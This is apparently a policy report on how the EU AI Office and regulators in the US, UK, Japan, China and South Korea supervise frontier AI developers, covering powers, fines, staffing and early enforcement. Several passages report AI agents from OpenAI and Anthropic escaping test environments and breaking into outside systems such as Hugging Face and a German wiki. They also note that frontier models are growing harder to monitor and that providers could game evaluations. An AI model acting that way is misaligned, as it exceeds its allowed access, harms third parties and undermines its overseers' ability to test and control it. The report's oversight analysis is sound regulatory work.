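The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let officials ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. Officials can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging so that it does not see what they are testing. A provider that saw the test questions could prepare its answers or train the next version to pass.

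Each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the provider's risk of a leak. The Commission may appoint outside experts, who must maintain security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. It must check whether they have had contracts with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission need not remove one unless the expert's security is poor, there are serious doubts about their independence, or there is "manifest" proof that they do not qualify.

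The Commission can directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model. A member who voted for an alert about a model could therefore be appointed to evaluate it. The rules on independence mostly concern ties to companies and do not expressly prevent this.

A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit, which gives a court specific terms to review. It is unclear whether this power, like the duty to report incidents, covers a model still in research, since it may not legally be a GPAI model yet.

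### Commitments, orders and withdrawal

A provider of a top-tier model can try to end a case early by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. Suppose outside experts find that Model C breaks into business software more often than its developer reported. The developer might offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers. The Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can offer remedies without a formal finding that they broke the law. This saves both sides time but leaves unresolved whether the original conduct was legal.

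If there is no deal, the Commission can request measures under the European Commission's *Article 93* page. "Request" is a polite word for it, because ignoring one can lead to a fine. The Commission may ask a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
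- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

The article requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no extra condition for withdrawal, although a court would surely expect stronger reasons for that than for a request to correct paperwork.

The first item does not cover Article 55, which sets the top tier's special duties. If Model C's developer assessed the model's risks badly, the Commission could not use that item to order a better assessment. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious risk, restrict the model, or fine the developer. The recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces supports a wider reading, since it says that "compliance with the obligations" should be enforceable through such requests and does not exclude Article 55. But a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot add to its list.

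The Act gives providers the procedural rights that EU law already grants to manufacturers of other products. Broadly, the authority must give its reasons and normally let the company respond before it acts.

The Commission's procedural rules let it impose interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has violated the Act. The Act's own articles on model enforcement do not mention interim measures, so a provider blocked this way could argue that the Commission had used procedural rules to give itself a new power.

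Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off European customers.

### How large a fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- violates the relevant rules of the Act
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- fails to comply with a requested measure
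- refuses access for an evaluation

For a provider with €30 billion in worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, the maximum is:

€30 billion × 0.03 = €900 million

The €15 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. Model B's developer has a turnover of about $300 million, and 3 percent of that is $9 million, so its maximum is €15 million. A laboratory with no revenue faces the same maximum.

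Christoph mistakenly gives a lower cap, 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that fail to supply information or deny access. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page applies the same 3 percent cap to all four grounds, so the provider above risks a fine of up to €900 million for a misleading answer, not €300 million. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

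These are ceilings. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, as well as any commitments under the Code.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms, except for the Commission's internal papers and its correspondence with national authorities.

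A provider can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of the violation to impose a fine. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

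### What the Omnibus added

The Omnibus gave the Office sole supervision of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model or one from the same corporate group. This includes a developer's own chatbot, but not a recipe assistant that an unrelated company builds on the same model. The second is AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these platforms and search engines.

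The Council of the EU noted in slides on the proposal that the Commission already supervised AI in these platforms under the DSA. Without the change, Meta might have had to deal with the Commission under the DSA and national authorities under the AI Act over the same recommendation system.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when the same company made the underlying model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure, AI for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A business that only uses a platform's AI tools is also still supervised by its national authority.

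If a national authority suspects a violation in a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if it won't, why.

The new powers over systems are in several respects stronger than the older powers over models:

| | Case about a GPAI model | Case about an AI system in the Office's remit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Backed by fines | Voluntary if a "simple request"; compulsory if by decision |
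| Searches of premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Binding commitments | Top-tier providers only | Any company under investigation |
| Maximum fine for most violations | 3 percent or €15 million | 3 percent or €15 million |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3 percent or €15 million | 1 percent or €7.5 million |
| Maximum fine for banned practices | Does not apply | 7 percent or €35 million |
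| Daily penalties | No rate set | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |
| Publication of decisions | Not expressly required | Required |

During an inspection, officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot decide whether the investigation was necessary. Officials can carry out inspections only inside the EU, which limits the use of this power against developers whose engineers and records are in California.

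Daily penalties are meant to make a company stop stalling. A company with €30 billion in annual turnover earns about €82 million a day, so a 5 percent penalty would be roughly €4.1 million for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Commission cannot impose such penalties in a case about a model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties once, in a sentence about how to calculate them, but it neither expressly authorizes them nor sets a rate.

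The two sets of powers may overlap in practice. The Office can use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the rules for models. Records that officials find while investigating a chatbot could therefore become evidence in a case about the model behind it.

### Who can complain

The Office runs three channels, and which one a person can use depends on who they are.

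A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider has violated Articles 53 to 55, for example by failing to supply documentation the company needs. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company submits a signed form with its reasons and, if possible, evidence. Complaints are confidential but not anonymous, and PPC Land points out that the accused provider can get access to the file in its defense, so a small firm may hesitate to accuse the only supplier of a model it depends on. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the complainant may comment before the Commission closes them without a decision.

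Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but only for the AI systems that the Office supervises. It also requires a name.

Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can report violations anonymously through the whistleblower tool. Its secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. The tool covers models as well as systems and is probably most useful for violations that leave no trace outside the company, such as a hidden test result.

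None of these channels lets a member of the public complain about a model. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could instead complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act. This depends on a generous reading of the Act, and the institute concedes that nobody has confirmed it.

### Should the Commission be the enforcer?

The main argument for central supervision is that a frontier model is the same product in all 27 member states. A single enforcer can interpret "systemic risk" consistently, and developers cannot choose a lenient regulator. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads the case, so companies have some choice over who supervises them. Christoph writes that fragmentation has slowed GDPR enforcement, and that critics accuse some national authorities of applying the law inconsistently.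 Another argument for central supervision is that few countries could assemble a team able to examine a model's weights.

But the Commission is a political executive that also negotiates trade for the EU, and most of the developers it supervises are American. Suppose the US government offers to lower tariffs on European cars if the Commission drops its case against Model C's developer. The commissioners responsible for the trade deal would share responsibility for the case. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no legal guarantee of independence from it, unlike national data protection authorities, which are guaranteed independence from their governments. This lends some support to Leicht's worry that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile.

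Defenders can point to competition law, where the Commission has held the same two roles for decades. In July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion, a week before the Commission's president went to Washington to discuss tariffs. That is good evidence that combining the roles can work, though it is little help in judging how many cases the Commission may have quietly dropped.

Judicial review is also a weak check on inaction. A developer can challenge an unfair fine in court, but if the Commission decides not to investigate, there is usually no decision for anyone to challenge. The law gives the Commission wide discretion over whether to act. It may decline to act on a qualified alert after considering it, and it need not open a case when it suspects a violation. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported during the Omnibus negotiations that member states had replaced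 a proposed duty to act on reasonable suspicion with an option, even for the systems added by the Omnibus.

An independent agency would address the objection more directly, but EU case law limits how much discretion legislators can give to one, and deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes a lot of discretion. An easier remedy would be to require the Commission to publish its decisions on models, as it must for systems, and its reasons for declining to act on an alert. Article 101 only requires it to tell the AI Board about fines "as appropriate", and the governments on the Board may also be influenced by trade interests, such as their own car exports.

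## How has the AI Office used its powers, and does it have the staff?

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies but had not announced a model evaluation, an order or a fine. Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office has about 145 staff, roughly 40 of whom work on the safety of advanced models.

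### The year of dialogue

Until August 2026, the Office could not compel anyone to answer its questions. The European Commission says it used technical compliance dialogues that year to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

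How much the Office learned depended on the company. In May, according to The Star's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026), OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. The concern was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that at the end of July the Office and its outside evaluators were still having trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

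### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies are nevertheless legally obliged to answer, although the Commission can send a second request before fining a company that ignores the first.

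Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission asked providers in the top tier additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it had already been talking closely with them for months.

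The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Reports differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. The figure of more than 30 is probably the total, with a smaller group receiving the safety questions, but the Commission has not published a breakdown.

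The Commission confirmed the total on 1 September without naming any company. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also taken over a German wiki. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

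In October Virkkunen named two recipients of the Commission's information requests for the first time. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), she said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and had also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both American companies over the agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin, citing the same report, writes that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

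It is unclear whether these were new letters or the August ones. The topics Virkkunen listed in a speech on 14 October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) are almost the same as those in the August letters. But later reports date the requests to October, and if OpenAI and Anthropic were among the providers already in close dialogue with the Commission, it may have skipped them in August and written to them only after that dialogue proved disappointing.

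In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson's account summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

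Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies received" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

| Date | Step | Who says so |
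|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | Technical compliance dialogues | The Commission |
| 24 August 2026 | First formal requests | The Commission confirms the requests; Mätzler gives the date |
| October 2026 | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Virkkunen |
| October 2026 | Finding that their voluntary documents were insufficient | Euronews |
| November 2026 | Further questions to both about incidents | A Commission spokesperson |
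| December 2026 or January 2027 | Possible formal proceedings against both | Unnamed sources, through Bloomberg |

Bloomberg's sources also suggested a legal basis, saying the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to show that the break-ins caused one of the harms that make an incident reportable. It would still have to show that the Act covers models in testing, which lawyers dispute. Meta and Google have disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, but Bloomberg's report concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic.

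### How many people do the work

Published staff figures differ mostly because they count different things. A Commission official gave Soares (2026) the fullest breakdown, with 145 people in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Next Web puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. These safety staff figures are probably counts of the same unit on different dates.

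The safety team already has 38 people, and the Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote at the end of July that the EU was already adding these people, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and explains the procedure, so it is safer to treat the posts as still only planned.

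| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 145 | Everyone in the AI Office, July 2026 |
| 34 | Regulation and compliance team |
| 36, 38 or "over 40" | AI safety unit |
| 38 more | Additional posts, dependent on the 2027 budget |
| 60 | Outside experts on the Scientific Panel, who are not staff |
| At least 160 | Pour Demain's target for supervising GPAI models by 2030 |

Christoph cites the last figure from a report by the think tank Pour Demain. The report recommends that many staff for supervising general-purpose models alone, whereas the Office's current 145 include people who work on other matters, such as innovation policy, so the shortfall is more than 15. Even if everyone in the safety and compliance teams supervised models full time, and all 38 new posts went to the same work, the total would be 110.

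The AI Office gets some of its expertise from outside. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and can call on the Scientific Panel. In 2025 the Commission also tendered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with monitoring risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can run tests, but officials must still decide what the results mean under the Act and defend that decision in court.

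The UK AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office. In 2025 it reported more than 100, with funding of £66 million a year. It spends that money on research and testing and has no legal duties to enforce, so it doesn't need a team to answer developers' lawyers. The AI Office has to do research and testing as well as enforcement. However, it has a legal right of access to models, while the institute depends on developers' consent.

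Whether the safety unit's 38 people are enough depends on how many models they try to cover. Suppose testing Model C for one risk takes five people 20 business days, the minimum that the Code suggests testers usually need. Testing it for all four compulsory risks would take 400 person-days, or nearly two years of one person's time. The unit could do that for about twenty models a year if its members did nothing else, but they also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and write requests, so they could perhaps test five models a year properly. If tens of models are in the top tier, the Office will never independently test most of them.

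Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, estimates that only about 35 people work on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She also wants the Office to examine biological risks and loss of control without waiting for a visible warning. The Office took a broader approach with its August requests, at least on copyright, contacting more than 30 companies, though checking whether a summary exists takes far less work than testing a model.

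### The Digital Services Act as a yardstick

Christoph considers the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest precedent. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a formal request on 12 October 2023 and opened proceedings on 18 December. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, in the first fine under the DSA.

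If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic before Christmas, it will have moved about as fast from the October requests as it did against X. At that pace, a fine would come around the end of 2028.

The DSA record also shows that a request alone reveals little. The Star's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reported that the Commission wrote to 17 companies at once in January 2024. By mid-March it had opened a formal inquiry into one of them, AliExpress, according to IAPP's *European Commission requests information from multiple VLOPs, VLOSEs under DSA* (2024). The same week, it asked eight services about risks from generative AI. Microsoft's answer about Bing did not settle the matter, and nine weeks later the Commission sent a legally binding request with a ten-day deadline, according to its announcement, *Commission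 compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024). So a second round of questions, like November's to OpenAI and Anthropic, is an ordinary step and doesn't mean the Office has stalled.

The comparison is too favourable to the AI Office in some ways. Christoph notes that the DSA team was larger and had years of experience in competition cases. Its evidence was also easier to get. Part of the case against X concerned the blue checkmarks it sold to users, which anyone with an account could inspect. The evidence about an escaped agent is in the developer's internal logs, and the Office has to know what to ask for.

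Delay also matters more for AI models, because a model that escaped in July 2026 will be obsolete by 2028, whereas X's checkmarks were still there two years later. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another one. He thinks regulators should ask which powers would stop the next incident. Binding commitments may be more useful for that than a fine, and they come sooner. The Commission closed a DSA case about a TikTok rewards program in 105 days by making the company's promises binding.

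### Does the Office act too late?

After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that an agent had compromised another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog". Commission officials replied that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to Foo (2026). Both statements can be true, since Parliament does not see confidential reports to the Commission. But OpenAI traced the attack to its agents only a day before announcing it, so the Commission can have had little more than a day's notice. It received no formal notice of the RubyGems episode in May.

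Benifei was also one of five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, who warned the Commission on 18 May that the Office's resources did not seem "aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

Civil society groups mostly want the Office to use the stronger powers it already has. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners sent the Commission a letter asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organization helped write the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. In November the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute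 and test results, because the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The Commission answered publicly in September that it already had "everything in place". It could also argue that rushing a case is risky. If the Court of Justice ruled that the Act does not cover models in testing, the Office could no longer act against any developer over such models. Asking careful questions now makes that ruling less likely.

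That is a good reason to delay a fine but a weaker one to delay an evaluation. The Office can test a top-tier model without first finding a violation, and it must test the model before it can order the developer to reduce a risk. Pandit suggests, for example, restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. If the Office wants to be able to give such orders in 2027, it has to start testing soon, and testing is the work that the shortage of technical staff hinders most.

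### Objections from industry and Washington

Developers object to the burden and, increasingly, to the Act's reach. Mätzler described the first requests as "not as simple as the title may suggest", and top-tier providers had to answer more questions than others. His firm is paid by such providers, but the complaint about burden is fair for a small company that has never dealt with a regulator. It is much less persuasive for OpenAI or Anthropic, which both signed the Code and so should already have most of the records the Commission wants. Not all of the industry wants lighter regulation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the Hugging Face attack.

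The US government's objection is broader. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". He was not talking about the AI Act, but the first cases under it would be against two American companies, and Europe has no developer of similar standing to balance them.

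The usual reply is that the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever they are based. The August requests, which went to companies on three continents, support that, as do the binding requests to Chinese companies. But this answers a complaint about discrimination better than a complaint about the EU regulating conduct abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the failures occurred in their internal tests. This may be why the Commission keeps asking where the incidents affected the EU. If an agent broke into a European company's servers, the Commission would be protecting people in its own territory, but if every victim was elsewhere, it would have to argue that a developer's poor risk assessment endangers Europeans who use the developer's other models.

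The EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner. The Commission must decide whether to open its first cases while asking American politicians for help. A case could strain those talks, but dropping it would make it harder to argue that others should adopt Europe's rules.

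## Who supervises frontier developers outside the EU?

No supervisor outside the EU has all the powers over AI models that the AI Office has. In the American states, an agency receives developers' reports and the attorney general can sue developers that break the law. The US federal government and the United Kingdom have skilled testers, but they need developers' consent. China's internet regulator can keep a service off the market, but its rules do not cover a model that is never released. South Korea's science ministry has legal powers but is holding back on fines, and Japan relies on guidance.

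| Supervisor | Receives reports | Can demand documents | Tests models | Writes rules | Can order changes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, by legal right | Issues guidelines; the Commission can change the compute threshold | Yes, including withdrawal | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Yes | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | No | May accept federal guidance in place of state incident rules | Only through a court | $1 million per violation |
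| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services and Attorney General (from 2027) | Yes | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | No | Recommends updates from 2028 | Only through a court | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: emergency agency and Attorney General (from 2027) | Yes | Attorney General, in an investigation or lawsuit | No; private auditors check companies from 2028 | May accept equivalent federal rules | Only through a court | $1 million, then $3 million |
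| US federal testers | Voluntary | No | By agreement | Voluntary standards | No | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | No | By agreement | No | No | None |
| China's Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Yes | Requires an assessment before release | Yes | Yes | Set mostly by other laws |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes | Yes | By agreement, through a safety institute | Yes | Yes | 30 million won, after a grace period |
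| Japan's government | Mainly from public bodies and their suppliers | Can investigate harmful cases | By agreement | Guidelines | Guidance only | None |

### The American states

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. New York will divide the work similarly between its attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Latham & Watkins notes that private individuals cannot sue under the Illinois act.

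New York and Illinois will know which companies they supervise, because large developers must file a disclosure statement. They must renew it every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. The Illinois statement names the company's owners, addresses and contacts. California has no such register, so its officials must work out which companies have passed a compute threshold, though outsiders can rarely check this. Illinois will also charge large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme.

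State agencies have little experience with frontier models. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They want supervisors to have investigative powers and narrow rule-making powers, since officials often learn which details they need only after something goes wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, outside experts wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape and what incentives OpenAI had given the agents. California's frontier law gives the emergency office no express power to ask such questions.

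State penalties are also small compared with EU fines. Model C's developer, with $5 billion in annual revenue, faces a maximum EU fine of:

$5 billion × 0.03 = $150 million

That is 150 times California's $1 million maximum for one violation, an amount the developer takes in within two hours, and 50 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

An attorney general who proved ten violations could seek $10 million in California and up to $28 million in New York or Illinois, if the court counted each one separately. However, California's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so Model B's developer faces no fine under that clause for failing to report a critical safety incident, even though California requires the report.

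A lawsuit can harm a company beyond the maximum fine of $1 million. The attorney general can obtain internal messages and question executives under oath, and much of the evidence may become public. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars may fear this more than the fine.

### Washington's testers

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test major models before and after release. It cannot require access to a model or order a developer to fix problems it finds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, puts its yearly appropriation at $15 million, far less than the £66 million that the UK's institute receives.

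Claude Mythos shifted attention towards the security agencies. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026. Two months later, Trump's executive order on voluntary early access made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for choosing the models. Arnold and Llerena see the response to Mythos as a sign that the federal government will take the lead whenever a model raises serious national security concerns.

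They are probably right that the federal government will be the one to act, since only it can combine model tests with classified knowledge of who might misuse the model. But it has led by persuasion, since both the early-access scheme and the September accord are voluntary.

Government persuasion can still be forceful, because the government is a large customer and can make trouble for an uncooperative company in other ways. The public can't easily see this pressure, and the company may not dare to challenge it. LawAI, a legal research group, therefore wants Congress to create powers that are "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate".

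### Could Congress replace the state laws?

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws could not preempt them on its own, and it did not deter New York from finalizing its act three months later or Illinois from passing one the following summer.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, made the first detailed attempt at a federal replacement in June 2026 with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, nearly seven times its current funding, and let it pay technical experts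 more than the normal federal scale allows. It also covered workforce training and AI literacy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should narrow its preemption and somewhat strengthen the federal powers before passing it. Both conditions are sensible, because the states would be giving up existing laws in exchange for an agency that still had to hire most of its staff. Three years is also a long time in this field. If the new federal supervisor took two of them to become effective, developers would have very little supervision in the meantime.

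In July the two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models and sets one national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, says in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill includes mandatory safety frameworks, independent checks and enforcement powers. The group objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. If the act also displaced the states' whistleblower rules, some employees would have less protection than they have now.

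Senators were meanwhile discussing a stronger draft bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. None of the three state laws lets the government block a model, so the draft would have protected the public more than the laws it replaced, provided that the government was willing to use that power.

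The draft did not advance before the election. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Bullis (2026) reported dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the bipartisan talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

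Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Unpassed bills expire with the old Congress, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again. Any new bill, strict or light, also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the new Congress as an opening for light rules that address the main concerns. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer light rules anyway.

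A bargain is conceivable because Trump wants to override the state laws, many Democrats want binding duties on developers, and neither side can get what it wants alone. Supporters of state regulation can wait, because without a federal statute California's law stays in force and the New York and Illinois laws begin on 1 January. The AI companies have more reason to want a deal, since they would have to follow all three state laws.

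### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic, one of those companies, has asked for much more than the state laws require. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

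David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because resident evaluators and a three-month wait would burden a new competitor more than they would burden Anthropic, and a company that helps to write the rules will know how to comply with them.

However, the waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own research, and a start-up far behind the frontier would have no dangerous model to delay. Who bore the burden would depend largely on how Congress defined a frontier developer. If the definition were updated to cover only developers of the most capable models, the burden would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals. A fixed compute threshold would gradually bring in smaller companies, as is happening in the EU, and strengthen Sacks's criticism each year.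 His reaction also suggests that the president would be reluctant to sign such a bill.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK AI Security Institute tests what models can do, how well their safeguards resist attack, and how much they add to what a person could already achieve. Schwab and colleagues found this last kind of test, called a human uplift test, in only two of the documents they examined, one from the institute and the EU's Code.

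Britain has some binding rules on AI-generated material, in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Schwab and colleagues counted twelve relevant provisions in the two statutes, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Japan's government may have more influence over companies than its weak legal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", citing telecommunications security guidance that never named its target, though everybody understood what the target was. The government also uses its purchasing power. A 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to go through checks and tests before release and after major model updates.

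This account comes from one anonymous expert, so it shows how informal pressure can work but not how often it does. A California frontier developer may also feel less bound by a ministry's unwritten expectations than a Japanese telecommunications company does. The purchasing rules do not affect a developer that sells nothing to the Japanese government.

### China and South Korea

The Cyberspace Administration of China can check a service before its public release through compulsory registration and security assessment, which the AI Office does not routinely do. The generative AI measures mostly leave punishment to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection, but officials can order a provider to correct a violation and suspend its service if it refuses.

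The Chinese state is also paying more attention to severe risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report in which a government-affiliated research institute tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk. One of the institute's concerns was how often untrained people could get complete attack code.

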